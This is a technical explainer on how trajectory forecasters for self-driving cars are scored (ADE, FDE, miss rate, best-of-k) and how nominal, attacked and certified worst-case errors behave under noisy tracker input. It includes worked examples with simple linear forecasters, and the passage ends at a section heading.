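# Certified and nominal error in trajectory forecasting: measuring how far a forecast can go wrong when its input is noisy

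## What a trajectory forecaster does and how its error is usually reported

Trajectory forecasting means predicting where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from their positions over the last few. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these forecasts to choose a path through space they share with other people. The model that makes the prediction, called the forecaster, is now usually a neural network. Researchers rank forecasters by the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions.

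A forecaster can rank well and still be very unstable. EqMotion, a neural forecaster published in 2023, predicts a pedestrian's position 4.8 seconds ahead with an average error of 1.12 m on TrajNet++, a standard collection of recorded pedestrian tracks. This is a respectable score, since a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about six metres in that time. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to the observed track that would spoil EqMotion's forecast. In one street scene, they found a change that moved the forecast by more than 2 m, which can be the distance between a pedestrian on the kerb and one in the lane. Their experiments cap the change at a total length of 0.1 m over all nine observed positions, or about 3 cm per position if every position moves equally.

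### The task

The software of a self-driving car typically runs as a chain. A detector finds road users in the camera or lidar (laser-ranging) data, and a tracker links the detections from frame to frame to give each road user a history of positions. The forecaster uses that history to predict future positions, and a planner uses the forecast to choose the car's own motion. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that errors from the sensors and the detector combine with the forecaster's own errors before reaching the planner.

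In symbols, let $(x_t, y_t)$ be a person's position on the ground at step $t$, with $t = 0$ for the present. The common pedestrian set-up has 9 observed and 12 predicted positions, 0.4 s apart:

$$(x_{-8}, y_{-8}, \dots, x_0, y_0) \;\longmapsto\; (\hat{x}_1, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{12}, \hat{y}_{12})$$

So the forecaster turns 18 numbers into 24. The observed positions span 3.2 s, and the last predicted one lies 4.8 s ahead. Most forecasters also read the tracks of neighbouring pedestrians, since people steer around one another, and some read a map. The constant-velocity model, the crudest useful forecaster, ignores neighbours and maps and assumes that the person will keep going at their present speed and direction.

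Set-ups differ a little even among pedestrian benchmarks. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, gave nine positions to the forecasters they tested on TrajNet++ and eight to the others, following each benchmark's convention. *The Atlas Benchmark* (2022) describes the protocol of the older TrajNet benchmark as 3.2 s observed and 4.8 s predicted. With eight positions instead of nine, noise can act on 16 input coordinates instead of 18, which affects any later comparison of how much noise two forecasters can take.

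Vehicle benchmarks have longer horizons and often shorter sampling intervals. Argoverse 2 supplies 50 observed positions at intervals of 0.1 s and requires a forecast of the next 60, which cover 6 s. nuScenes also has a 6 s horizon, but the Waymo benchmark averages the error over several horizons (3, 5 and 8 s, for example), so *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) warns that scores on the two are not directly comparable. Error depends heavily on the horizon and the speed of the traffic. In figures collected by Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, the same constant-velocity model's forecast ends 1.14 m from the true position on the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings and 9.09 m from it on nuScenes.

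### ADE, FDE and miss rate

Two distances dominate the literature. Write $\hat{p}_t$ for the predicted position at step $t$, $p_t$ for the true one and $T$ for the number of predicted steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) of one forecast are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert,$$

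where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Take a pedestrian who has been walking along the x-axis at 0.5 m per step. A constant-velocity forecast continues the line, while the pedestrian in fact slows down and drifts to the left:

| Step | Predicted (m) | True (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.47, 0.04) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.88, 0.16) | 0.20 |
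| 3 | (1.50, 0.00) | (1.20, 0.40) | 0.50 |

At step 3 the forecast is off by 0.30 m in one direction and 0.40 m in the other, so the FDE is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50 m. The ADE is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.25 m. FDE is usually well above ADE because errors tend to grow along the forecast. D-Pool, a pedestrian forecaster that Saadatnejad and colleagues tested, has an FDE of 1.23 m and an ADE of 0.57 m on TrajNet++.

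A benchmark score is the mean of these values over all test tracks, and a mean can hide a rare large error. Suppose that five forecasts have FDEs of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 6.2 m. The mean is 2.0 m, although four of the five pedestrians ended up within 1.5 m of the prediction and the fifth was nowhere near it. The miss rate picks up such cases. It is the share of the $N$ test tracks whose final error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

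$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{FDE}_i > \tau\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ = 2 m, the miss rate in the example is one in five, or 20%. The drawback is that a miss by 2.1 m and a miss by 20 m count the same.

### Several futures and the best-of-k error

Past motion rarely determines where someone will go next. Someone who walks up to a kerb may cross, wait or turn along the pavement, and the same 3.2 s of history is consistent with all three. A forecaster that outputs a single trajectory has to pick one of these or predict a path in between that nobody will take. Many forecasters therefore output several trajectories, and some also give each one a probability.

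The usual way to score such a set is the best-of-k error, which papers also call minADE or minFDE. The evaluator computes the error of each of the $k$ predicted futures and keeps only the smallest:

$$\text{minFDE}_k = \min_{j = 1, \dots, k} \lVert \hat{p}_T^{(j)} - p_T \rVert$$

Suppose a forecaster predicts three futures for the same track. One is the constant-velocity forecast above, and the other two end at (1.30, 0.40) and (1.20, −0.80). The true end point is (1.20, 0.40), so the final errors are 0.50, 0.10 and 1.20 m, and the best-of-3 FDE is 0.10 m. The evaluator takes the minimum ADE separately, so the reported ADE and FDE may come from different predicted futures. Under a best-of-$k$ miss rate, a track counts as a miss only if all $k$ futures end too far from the true end point.

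The choice of $k$ strongly affects the score. Early pedestrian benchmarks allow 20 futures, nuScenes has separate rankings for 5 and 10, and Argoverse allows 6. In a road test by Zabolotnii and colleagues, the FDE of one forecaster, GATraj, fell from 3.59 m with one future to 2.01 m with five and 1.56 m with ten. Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), who introduced TrajNet++ in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, argue for $k$ = 3 because a model with 20 attempts can score well by spreading its predictions evenly over the area, without using the input at all. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) still report best-of-20 errors in *TrajRS*, though they also consider whether *all* the predicted futures stay close to the truth.

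That second question is closer to what a planner needs. The best-of-k error chooses among the candidates using the true future, which is unavailable to the planner. The planner has to react to the whole set, including an unlikely trajectory that sends a pedestrian into the road for no reason.

### The benchmarks and their tidy tracks

Five datasets come up again and again in work on input noise.

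| Dataset | What it holds | Usual set-up |
|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | Pedestrians in crowded places, positions in metres | 8 steps in, 12 out, best of 20 |
| TrajNet++ | Pedestrian tracks from ETH, UCY and other sources, with one fixed data split | 9 steps in, 12 out; its makers propose best of 3 |
| Stanford Drone | Road users seen from above, positions in pixels | 8 steps in, 12 out, best of 20 |
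| nuScenes | City traffic recorded from sensor-equipped cars | 6 s ahead, best of 5 or 10 |
| rounD | Road users at German roundabouts, filmed by drone | Varies from study to study |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable. MID, a diffusion model, has an ADE of 5.87 pixels on Stanford Drone, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 m for it on ETH/UCY. Scores also depend on which scenes a dataset includes. A person who stands still is easy to forecast, so a dataset full of such people lowers every model's error. Kothari and colleagues therefore removed static scenes from TrajNet++ and sampled mostly scenes in which pedestrians react to one another. EqMotion's 1.12 m comes from that harder selection and from a single predicted future, so it is not comparable with a best-of-20 figure from ETH/UCY.

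Even on one dataset, the reported error is less precise than its three decimals suggest. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) trained forecasters on Argoverse 2 with 4.5 s of history and varied only the spacing of the observed positions. ADAPT's best-of-6 FDE was 1.45 m at a spacing of 0.25 s but 2.21 m at 0.1 s, even though the input was more detailed. *STEP* also retrained each model on nine different splits of the data, and for some models the scores varied enough to change the ranking, so a lead of a few centimetres in a published table may be due to the choice of split.

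All these benchmarks also use curated tracks as inputs. Human labellers and processing software have cleaned both the observed positions and the true futures, sometimes using later frames to correct earlier ones. A forecaster in a car on the road has only what the tracker has produced so far, with no later frames to correct it. Saadatnejad and colleagues cite average localisation errors of more than 0.2 m per frame, far above the few centimetres in the EqMotion case.

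Zabolotnii and colleagues tested four learned forecasters on the output of a real detector and tracker by replaying 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete driving system. With one predicted future each, none beat the constant-velocity model, which had an FDE of 2.97 m against 3.28 to 5.21 m for the learned forecasters. On ETH/UCY, three of the same four have published best-of-20 FDEs of 0.29 to 0.48 m, against 1.14 m for constant velocity. Noisy input is only part of the explanation. The forecasters had been trained on data from other places, many people in the Tartu recordings stood still (which suits a constant-velocity model), the "true" positions came from the same imperfect tracker, and a low error is much easier to achieve with the best of 20 predictions than with one. The test shows that a benchmark score is weak evidence about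 performance behind a live tracker, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in accuracy the noise caused.

### Nominal, attacked and certified error

To isolate the effect of noise, an evaluator holds the forecaster and the scene fixed and alters only the observed positions. Error on clean inputs is a poor predictor of error on altered ones. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares three kinds of model whose ADE and FDE on clean intersection data are all below 0.08, and finds that they differ in sensitivity to altered inputs. The ranking of forecasters can also reverse, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) shows on rounD. Trajectron++ had a clean ADE of 0.12 m and ADAPT had 0.54 m, but under deliberate disturbances of up to 0.25 m, their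 ADEs rose to 4.99 m and 0.66 m, respectively.

An evaluator who wants to know how bad things can get first fixes the set of altered inputs to consider, the perturbation set. The quantity of interest is then the worst-case error, the largest ADE or FDE that any input in that set produces. Nobody can try every input, so in practice three other figures stand around it:

- **Nominal error** is the ADE or FDE on the clean recorded input; since that input belongs to the perturbation set, the worst case is at least this large.
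- **Attacked error** is the largest error that a search through the perturbation set has found, and it bounds the worst case from below, usually more tightly.
- **Certified error** is a value that the error provably cannot exceed anywhere in the perturbation set, and it bounds the worst case from above.

For one forecaster, one metric and one perturbation set, they line up as

$$\text{nominal} \;\le\; \text{attacked} \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \text{certified},$$

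provided that the search keeps the clean input among its candidates. A stronger search can only raise the attacked error, and a sharper proof can only lower the certified one.

Bahari and colleagues report all three kinds of figure for a subset of TrajNet++, again with input changes of total length 0.1 m at most. The nominal FDE is 1.12 m, the attacked FDE 1.73 m and the certified FDE 1.87 m. The certified figure applies to a smoothed forecaster, which runs EqMotion on 100 deliberately noised copies of the input and takes the median of the outputs. The worst case for EqMotion as published is therefore at least 1.73 m, but these results give no upper limit for it.

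## Choosing the input noise the figure must cover

The attacked and certified errors in the EqMotion example apply to one perturbation set, which allows changes of at most 0.1 m to a single pedestrian's track. Enlarging the set can raise the worst-case error but not lower it, while a set of a different shape may do either. Before searching for an attack or proving a bound, an evaluator therefore has to decide which inputs may change, how to measure a change and how large a change to allow. Ideally, these choices are based on the errors that real trackers make, but in practice the proof method often determines how changes are measured.

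### Which inputs may change

The usual choice is to alter only the track of the target, the road user being forecast, and leave the neighbours' tracks as recorded. This isolates the forecaster's response to one person's motion. But most forecasters also use the neighbours' tracks, and a tracker that misplaces one pedestrian in a crowd probably misplaces the others too. Bahari and colleagues tried both versions on smoothed EqMotion and reported the final bound half-diameter (FBD), half the diagonal of the box that provably contains the last predicted position. The FBD was 0.99 m when only the target's track could change and 1.21 m when every pedestrian's could. The nominal FDE was 1.13 m in both cases.

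When several tracks may change, they normally share one budget. In *TrajRS*, for example, Zhang and colleagues stack all the pedestrians' tracks into a single vector, and the radius limits the change to the whole vector. With ten pedestrians and nine positions each, a budget of 0.1 m allows about 1 cm per position if all positions move equally. The shared set includes every change to the target alone that fits the same budget, so a guarantee for the shared set is stronger than one for the target alone, but it allows very little noise per person when the whole scene is noisy.

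If a forecaster reads a map, the evaluator must also decide whether the figure covers errors in that map. A lane centreline drawn 20 cm too far to the left can be covered by a limit in metres, like the one used for the tracks. A pedestrian crossing missing from an outdated map can't, so the evaluator has to list such changes one by one. A figure that allows changes only to the tracks assumes that the map is correct. It also leaves out errors in the car's estimate of its own position, which shift all the tracks together relative to the map. The pedestrians keep their distances from one another, but one of them may appear on the wrong side of the kerb.

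### One budget, a limit per position, or limits on the motion

Let $d_t$ be the displacement of the observed position at step $t$. The common choice limits the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\sqrt{\lVert d_{-8}\rVert^2 + \lVert d_{-7}\rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert d_0\rVert^2} \;\le\; R$$

If all $n$ positions move by the same distance $e$, the left side equals $e\sqrt{n}$. For nine positions the factor is 3, so R = 0.1 m allows 3.3 cm per position, and an error of 20 cm at every position needs R = 0.6 m. If the displacements differ, 3.3 cm is the limit on their root mean square. The same R means something else for a different number of positions:

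| Observed positions | Displacement per position at R = 0.1 m | R needed for 20 cm at every position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 cm | 0.57 m |
| 9 | 3.3 cm | 0.60 m |
| 12 | 2.9 cm | 0.69 m |
| 50 (Argoverse 2) | 1.4 cm | 1.41 m |

The main argument for the Euclidean budget is that guarantees have been proved for it. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every coordinate, and the resulting guarantee limits the effect of any change whose Euclidean length is within the radius. It applies whatever the cause of the change, including slow tracker drift and deliberate attacks. The drawback is that the budget doesn't restrict how the change is distributed over the track, so one position may move the full 10 cm while the other eight stay fixed.

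A limit per position, such as "each position is within 20 cm of the recorded one", is closer to how an engineer would describe a sensor, and its meaning doesn't depend on the sampling rate. An evaluator can cover it with a Euclidean guarantee, but that guarantee also covers tracks that break the limit. For nine positions, the ball with R = 0.6 m contains every track within 20 cm per position, but it also contains a track with one position off by 60 cm, and the certified error has to cover both. Some attacks limit x and y separately. The allowed region around each recorded position is then a square, whose corners are 1.41 times as far from that position as the stated limit.

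Neither kind of limit separates harmless changes from harmful ones. For example, a constant-velocity model might compute speed and direction from the last two positions of a pedestrian who covers 0.5 m per step. If all nine input positions shift forward by 3 cm, the change has a length of 9 cm and the forecast moves by 3 cm. If only the last two positions change, the earlier one by 3 cm backward and the later one by 3 cm forward, the change has a length of 4.2 cm. But the apparent step grows to 0.56 m, and after 12 steps the forecast ends 0.75 m too far ahead.

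Limits on acceleration and steering describe what a road user could do. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) changes a driver's acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature of the path by at most 0.05 per metre. It then recomputes the track step by step, using acceleration to find the new speed, speed and curvature to find the new heading, and speed and heading to find the next position. It also caps the resulting curvature at 0.2 per metre (a minimum turning radius of 5 m) and keeps accelerations within the range found in the data.

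These limits do not keep a track close to the recorded one. An extra 2 m/s² of acceleration moves a car 1.4 m ahead of its recorded position within 1.2 s, and about 10 m ahead within the 3.2 s of a pedestrian benchmark. Schumann and colleagues therefore also limited the displacement to 0.9 m, which is the space on either side of a 1.7 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane.

A displacement limit without motion limits allows physically impossible movement. With only the 0.9 m cap, the tracks that raised the error of the forecaster Trajectron++ most implied average accelerations of 47 to 56 m/s², around five times gravity, and turning radii of 5 cm or less. Attacks on acceleration and steering raised the error far less. The shorter the time between positions, the smaller the change that makes a track physically impossible. A track that zigzags by 3.3 cm to either side implies an acceleration of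 0.8 m/s² if its positions are 0.4 s apart, which a pedestrian can manage, but 13 m/s² if they are 0.1 s apart.

To put noise in positions and noise in accelerations on a comparable scale, Schumann and colleagues use a conversion in their later study of smoothing:

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position noise, $\sigma_a$ that of the acceleration noise, $H$ the number of observed positions and $\Delta t$ the interval between them. The effects of random accelerations accumulate because each one displaces every later position. After $H$ steps the variance of the position is roughly $\sigma_a^2 \Delta t^4 H^3 / 3$, and setting this equal to $\sigma^2$ gives the formula. For 12 positions at intervals of 0.1 s, position noise of 0.25 m corresponds to acceleration noise of 1.04 m/s². The researchers call the comparison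 approximate, and the two kinds of noise match only at the end of the track because acceleration noise displaces earlier positions less.

### Judging a radius by tracker errors

Saadatnejad and colleagues cite an average localisation error of more than 0.2 m per frame, which gives a first reference point for R. Over nine positions, this error corresponds to an R of at least 0.6 m, six times the radius in the EqMotion example.

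Even a much better tracker would rarely keep its error over a whole track within R = 0.1 m. If its errors were independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of only 5 cm in x and in y, the error vector for a nine-position track would have a typical length of 5 cm × √18 = 21 cm. Only about one track in 4,200 would fall within R = 0.1 m, and covering 95% of tracks would require R = 0.27 m.

Hand-annotated tracks are not exact on this scale either. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) assigns annotated pedestrian positions a standard deviation of 0.1 m for annotation noise. This value is assumed rather than measured, but if it is about right, the Euclidean distance between the "clean" input as a whole and the pedestrian's true positions is typically about 0.4 m.

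For vehicles, the usual matching rules allow far larger errors. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) matches a detection to an annotated vehicle if the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. Under this rule, a box of the right size can be too far forward by a third of the car's length, or 1.5 m for a 4.5 m car.

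By these measures, a figure for R = 0.1 m shows how sharply a forecaster reacts to small changes, but it does not cover the noise in an ordinary tracker's output. Per-position limits of 0.25 m and above, such as the 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m in the smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues, are nearer to the right size. The 0.9 m limit comes from the width of a lane, so it describes how far a driver might deviate rather than how large a sensor's error might be.

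An evaluator who knows which tracker will supply the forecaster's input can measure the radius R. The evaluator runs the tracker on annotated recordings, subtracts the annotated positions from its output, computes the Euclidean length of the error over each window of nine positions, and sets R to, say, the 95th percentile of these lengths. Da Silva Martins and colleagues similarly fit a distribution to the error sizes of a baseline tracker on the training footage to make their training noise realistic. The evaluator should fix the percentile in advance, because a smaller R narrows the guaranteed range around the forecast and so always gives a more flattering figure.

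### Forecasts from real tracker output

The Tartu recordings did not show how much of the loss in accuracy was due to noise. The cleanest comparison is in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021), which uses the Lyft dataset, recorded by self-driving cars in Palo Alto, to forecast 5 s ahead from 1 s of history. It compares three networks that all receive an overhead image of the map and recent detections. The first receives no information about which detections belong to the same road user. The second has these links drawn into the image, and the third reads each road user's track through an additional recurrent network.

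With the dataset's own tracks, the two networks that use tracks were slightly better than the track-free one. Trabelsi and colleagues then replaced those tracks with the output of a tracker that had won the nuScenes tracking challenge:

| Network | ADE, dataset's tracks | ADE, real tracker | FDE, dataset's tracks | FDE, real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-free | 1.38 m | 1.38 m | 2.58 m | 2.58 m |
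| Links in the image | 1.33 m | 1.48 m | 2.56 m | 3.01 m |
| Recurrent network | 1.35 m | 1.49 m | 2.55 m | 2.99 m |

The FDE of the track-based networks rose by 17 to 18%, which left it higher than that of the network that ignores tracks. That network's FDE did not change because its detections stayed the same, so most of the rise probably comes from wrong links between detections rather than misplaced detections. A test with noisier detections could well show a larger increase in error.

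In the nuScenes study, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of their forecaster on different data and tested both on the same tracks from a real detector and tracker. The version trained on annotated histories had an FDE of 1.49 m at 3 s, and the version trained on tracked histories had 1.19 m (reading the published 148.8 and 118.5 as centimetres). On strongly curved paths, the errors were 3.60 and 2.91 m. Training on the same kind of noise as in the test data thus removed about a fifth of the error. These figures cover only road users the detector found, at a setting where it finds 60% of them, and the error rises somewhat at a setting where it finds 80%. Road users it misses have no forecast and so no displacement error.

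Da Silva Martins and colleagues extend this comparison to three recent pedestrian forecasters, using surveillance video and a tracker called BoT-SORT. They trained on the first 80% of each video and tested on tracker output from the rest. On the Oxford Town Centre footage, the best-of-20 FDE in metres was:

| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated tracks | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
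| Annotated tracks, with a Kalman filter smoothing the test input | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Tracker output | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Annotated tracks plus simulated tracker noise | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| The same, guided by a model trained on clean tracks | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

A forecaster's loss from noisy input depends on its training, and for VISTA the difference is more than threefold. Every figure in the table comes from tracker output, so the table does not show how far each model's error rose above its clean-input level. A filter in front of the forecaster can greatly affect the error, so an evaluator should test the two as one system if they will run as one. The models' uncertainty estimates also become less reliable. For VISTA trained on annotated tracks, the regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time contained it 26% of the time.

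### Correlated errors, lost tracks and identity switches

Tracker errors tend to persist from one step to the next, because trackers filter their estimates over time. Da Silva Martins and colleagues imitate this with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random drift that keeps returning towards zero:

$$n_{t+1} = (1 - \theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma_i \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\sigma_i$ sets the strength for pedestrian $i$, and $\theta$ sets how fast old errors fade. With the paper's value of $\theta = 0.15$ and time counted in steps, 85% of each error carries over to the next position, and about a quarter of the first position's error remains at the ninth. Training with this noise gave VISTA an FDE of 0.65 m on tracker output, against 1.13 m with independent Gaussian noise. For MART, the corresponding FDEs were 0.89 m and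 0.94 m, so correlation matters much more for some forecasters than for others.

A Euclidean guarantee covers correlated noise as long as the noise's total length stays within R. But the ball also contains jagged changes that a filtering tracker rarely produces, and these may determine the worst case. If they do, the certified error can be correct but much higher than any error the tracker would cause.

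Lost tracks and identity switches lie far outside any small ball, and they are common. According to *HiMAP* (2026), most reported IDF1 scores are below 72%, where 100% means the tracker follows every road user under the right identity throughout. If a tracker confuses a pedestrian with a companion 1 m away for four of the nine observed positions, the change has a length of 2 m, twenty times the radius in the EqMotion example.

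How much a missed detection changes the input depends on how the software fills the gap. For a pedestrian who walks steadily at 0.5 m per step, linear interpolation restores the missing position almost exactly, while repeating the nearest known position puts it 0.5 m off. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) tests forecasters on tracks filled by the second method, with a flag to mark the filled positions. Although the forecasters were trained on tracks with gaps, the best-of-6 miss rate of two learned baselines rose by 30 to 40% in relative terms as more positions went missing. The rise was only 3.6% for a forecaster that uses a planner to generate its candidate paths. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024), in *RealTraj*, filled simulated gaps for EqMotion by interpolation and still found a marked loss of accuracy.

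Trabelsi and colleagues simulated identity switches at a controlled rate. With a 1% chance per track of one wrong link at a single time step, the ADE of their recurrent version rose from 1.35 to 1.49 m. This rise is surprisingly large, because if only the affected 1% of forecasts had worsened, their error would have had to grow by 14 m on average. Either the switches also worsened the forecasts for other road users or they were more frequent than the stated rate suggests. The result is therefore better evidence that switches matter than of how much error a single switch adds.

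Enlarging the radius handles these errors poorly, because a ball big enough to contain a 2 m switch also contains many implausible tracks. These errors are discrete, so an evaluator can list them instead. If the present position is always available and at most two of the eight earlier ones are missing, there are only 36 possible gap patterns. With five neighbours close enough for a mix-up and eight moments at which it could end, there are 40 switched tracks. The evaluator can run the forecaster on all of them and take the largest error, which is the exact worst case for that list. Ordinary position noise also affects these tracks, so the full perturbation set consists of a small ball around each one.

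### Measurement noise and changed behaviour

An altered track can mean either that the sensors misreported a person's movement or that the person moved differently. The forecaster receives the same numbers in both cases, but the person's true future path may differ.

In the earlier pedestrian example, the last two positions each shifted by 3 cm, so the forecast ends 6.75 m ahead instead of 6 m. If the shift is measurement noise, the pedestrian still walks at the old speed and arrives at 6 m, so the forecast is wrong by 0.75 m. If the pedestrian did speed up and keeps the new pace, the forecast of 6.75 m is correct. An evaluator who still compares it with the recorded future, which ends at 6 m, would then wrongly report an error of 0.75 m.

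With vehicles, the recorded future may even become impossible. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a driver who turns left in the recording. A search for damaging changes to the car's past may leave it unable to make the turn. A forecast that the car will not turn left is then correct, but it counts as a large error against the recording. To avoid this, they alter the future along with the past, apply the same limits on acceleration and steering to both, and keep the altered future within 0.9 m of the recorded path, so that the recorded manoeuvre remains possible. These physical limits do not determine whether a driver with the altered past would still choose that manoeuvre.

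Physical limits have no such role when the change is measurement noise. A tracker can report a zigzag that no car could drive, and a forecaster has to cope with it unless a filter removes it first. Limits on acceleration would wrongly exclude these inputs. The two interpretations therefore call for different perturbation sets, and they also affect which figures an evaluator can use:

| Figure | Measurement noise | Changed behaviour |
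|---|---|---|
| Nominal error | Valid | Valid, for the recorded behaviour |
| Attacked or certified error against the recorded future | Valid | Valid only if the road user would still follow the recorded future |
| Distance between the forecasts for the recorded and the altered track | Valid as a measure of sensitivity | Valid as a measure of sensitivity, though some change in the forecast is desirable |
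| Bound half-diameter | Valid | Valid, because the true future plays no part in it |

Sometimes an evaluator can argue that the altered behaviour moves the true end point by at most a distance $D$. By the triangle inequality, the final error against the new end point is then at most the certified FDE plus $D$. With $D$ = 0.5 m, smoothed EqMotion's certified FDE of 1.87 m gives a bound of 2.37 m. The original EqMotion's FDE of 1.73 m under attack implies an error of at least 1.23 m against the new end point.

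## Defining worst-case displacement error, with an exact example

Once the evaluator has fixed the perturbation set, the worst-case error has a precise definition. Let $x$ be the whole observed track, $x_t$ the position at step $t$, $y$ the true final position and $f(x)$ the final position that the forecaster predicts. Then

$$\text{worst-case FDE} = \max_{\lVert r \rVert \le R} \lVert f(x + r) - y \rVert,$$

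where $r$ is the change to all observed coordinates taken together. Setting $r = 0$ gives the nominal FDE. The worst-case ADE has the same form, with the distance averaged over all predicted steps in place of the final one. The true position $y$ stays put while the input changes, as it should when the change is measurement noise.

### What a clean test leaves open

A clean test runs the forecaster only on the recorded tracks, so it shows the values of $f$ at those points but not the slope around them. The worst-case error depends on that slope.

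An artificial example shows how little a forecaster's outputs on the test tracks constrain its outputs on nearby inputs. We can add a sideways shift to any forecaster's output, equal to 100 times the distance between the input and the nearest test track. The shift is zero on the test tracks, so the nominal error and the benchmark score stay the same. But changing a test input by 0.1 m can now shift the forecast sideways by up to an extra 10 m.

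Real test sets also cover only a small part of the input space. A track of nine positions has 18 coordinates, but four numbers describe a steady walk in a straight line (two for position and two for velocity). The other 14 dimensions describe any unevenness in the walk. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found correlations of 0.91 to 1.0 between a pedestrian's successive displacements in the ETH/UCY recordings. Recorded tracks therefore lie close to steady walks, and the nominal error is little evidence of how a forecaster responds to changes in the other 14 dimensions, even though tracker noise has components in all 18.

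### Two forecasters with exact worst cases

For some simple forecasters, the worst case follows from a formula. The numbers below are calculations from the definition, not published measurements.

Suppose that the predicted final position is a weighted sum of the observed positions, $f(x) = \sum_t w_t x_t$, with the same weights for both coordinates. If the input changes by $r$, with $r_t$ the part at step $t$, the forecast moves by $\sum_t w_t r_t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this shift is at most $R\lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shift reaches this limit when each position moves in proportion to its weight, all along one line. Since that line can point in any direction, the shift can lead straight away from the truth, so

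$$\text{worst-case FDE} = \text{nominal FDE} + R\lVert w \rVert.$$

*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) proves the same identity for a single output and any way of measuring the length of the change.

The first forecaster extends the last two positions. Each future step repeats the latest displacement, $x_0 - x_{-1}$, so 12 steps ahead the forecast is

$$f(x) = x_0 + 12\,(x_0 - x_{-1}) = 13x_0 - 12x_{-1}.$$

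Here $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{13^2 + 12^2} = 17.7$. With R = 0.1 m, the end point can move by up to 1.77 m. This happens when the last position shifts about 7 cm in one direction and the position before it shifts about 7 cm in the opposite direction.

The second forecaster fits a straight line to all nine positions by least squares and reads off the line at step 12. Its weights are

$$w_t = \frac{1}{9} + \frac{16\,(t+4)}{60}, \qquad t = -8, \dots, 0,$$

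which run from −0.96 for the oldest position to 1.18 for the newest. Their length is $\sqrt{1/9 + 16^2/60} = 2.09$, so the same R moves the end point by only 0.21 m. The most damaging change tilts the whole track slightly: the newest position moves 5.6 cm one way, the oldest 4.6 cm the other way, and those in between move less.

Both forecasters have zero nominal error for a pedestrian who walks steadily in a straight line, but their worst-case errors differ by a factor of more than eight.

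| Perturbation set | Last two positions | Line through nine positions |
|---|---|---|
| Total change of at most 0.1 m | 1.77 m | 0.21 m |
| Total change of at most 0.6 m | 10.6 m | 1.26 m |
| Each position within 20 cm | 5.0 m | 1.09 m |

The last two rows give the exact increase in the worst case when a limit of 20 cm per position is replaced with the Euclidean ball of radius 0.6 m that covers it. The worst case rises by 15% for the line fit but more than doubles for the two-point rule, because the ball allows the entire 0.6 m perturbation to fall on the two positions that affect that rule's forecast.

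Faster sampling widens the gap between the two forecasters. At the Argoverse 2 settings, a two-point rule repeats a displacement measured over 0.1 s 60 times, so an input change of R = 0.1 m can move its end point by up to 8.6 m. The same change moves the end point of a line fitted through all 50 observed positions by at most 0.08 m. Extrapolating acceleration is even more sensitive to noise. If a forecaster takes the latest change in displacement from the last three positions and adds it again at every step, its weights 12 steps ahead are 91, −168 and 78, and a change of 0.1 m can move the end point by up to 20.6 m.

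The line fit has the shortest weight vector of any forecaster of this kind that uses nine positions and is exact for steady walkers. Exactness requires the weights to sum to 1 and the products $t\,w_t$ to sum to 12, and the least-squares weights are the shortest that satisfy both conditions. So no such forecaster can have a worst-case error below 0.21 m at R = 0.1 m.

This stability makes the line fit slower to respond to real changes. Suppose a pedestrian has walked at 0.5 m per step and then stops, so that the last two observed positions coincide. The two-point rule correctly predicts that the person will stay there. The line fit uses all eight positions, most of which show steady movement, so it puts the person 5.9 m further on. A forecaster has to react to real changes in the last few positions, but one track alone often isn't enough to distinguish them from noise.

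### Constant velocity on recorded pedestrians

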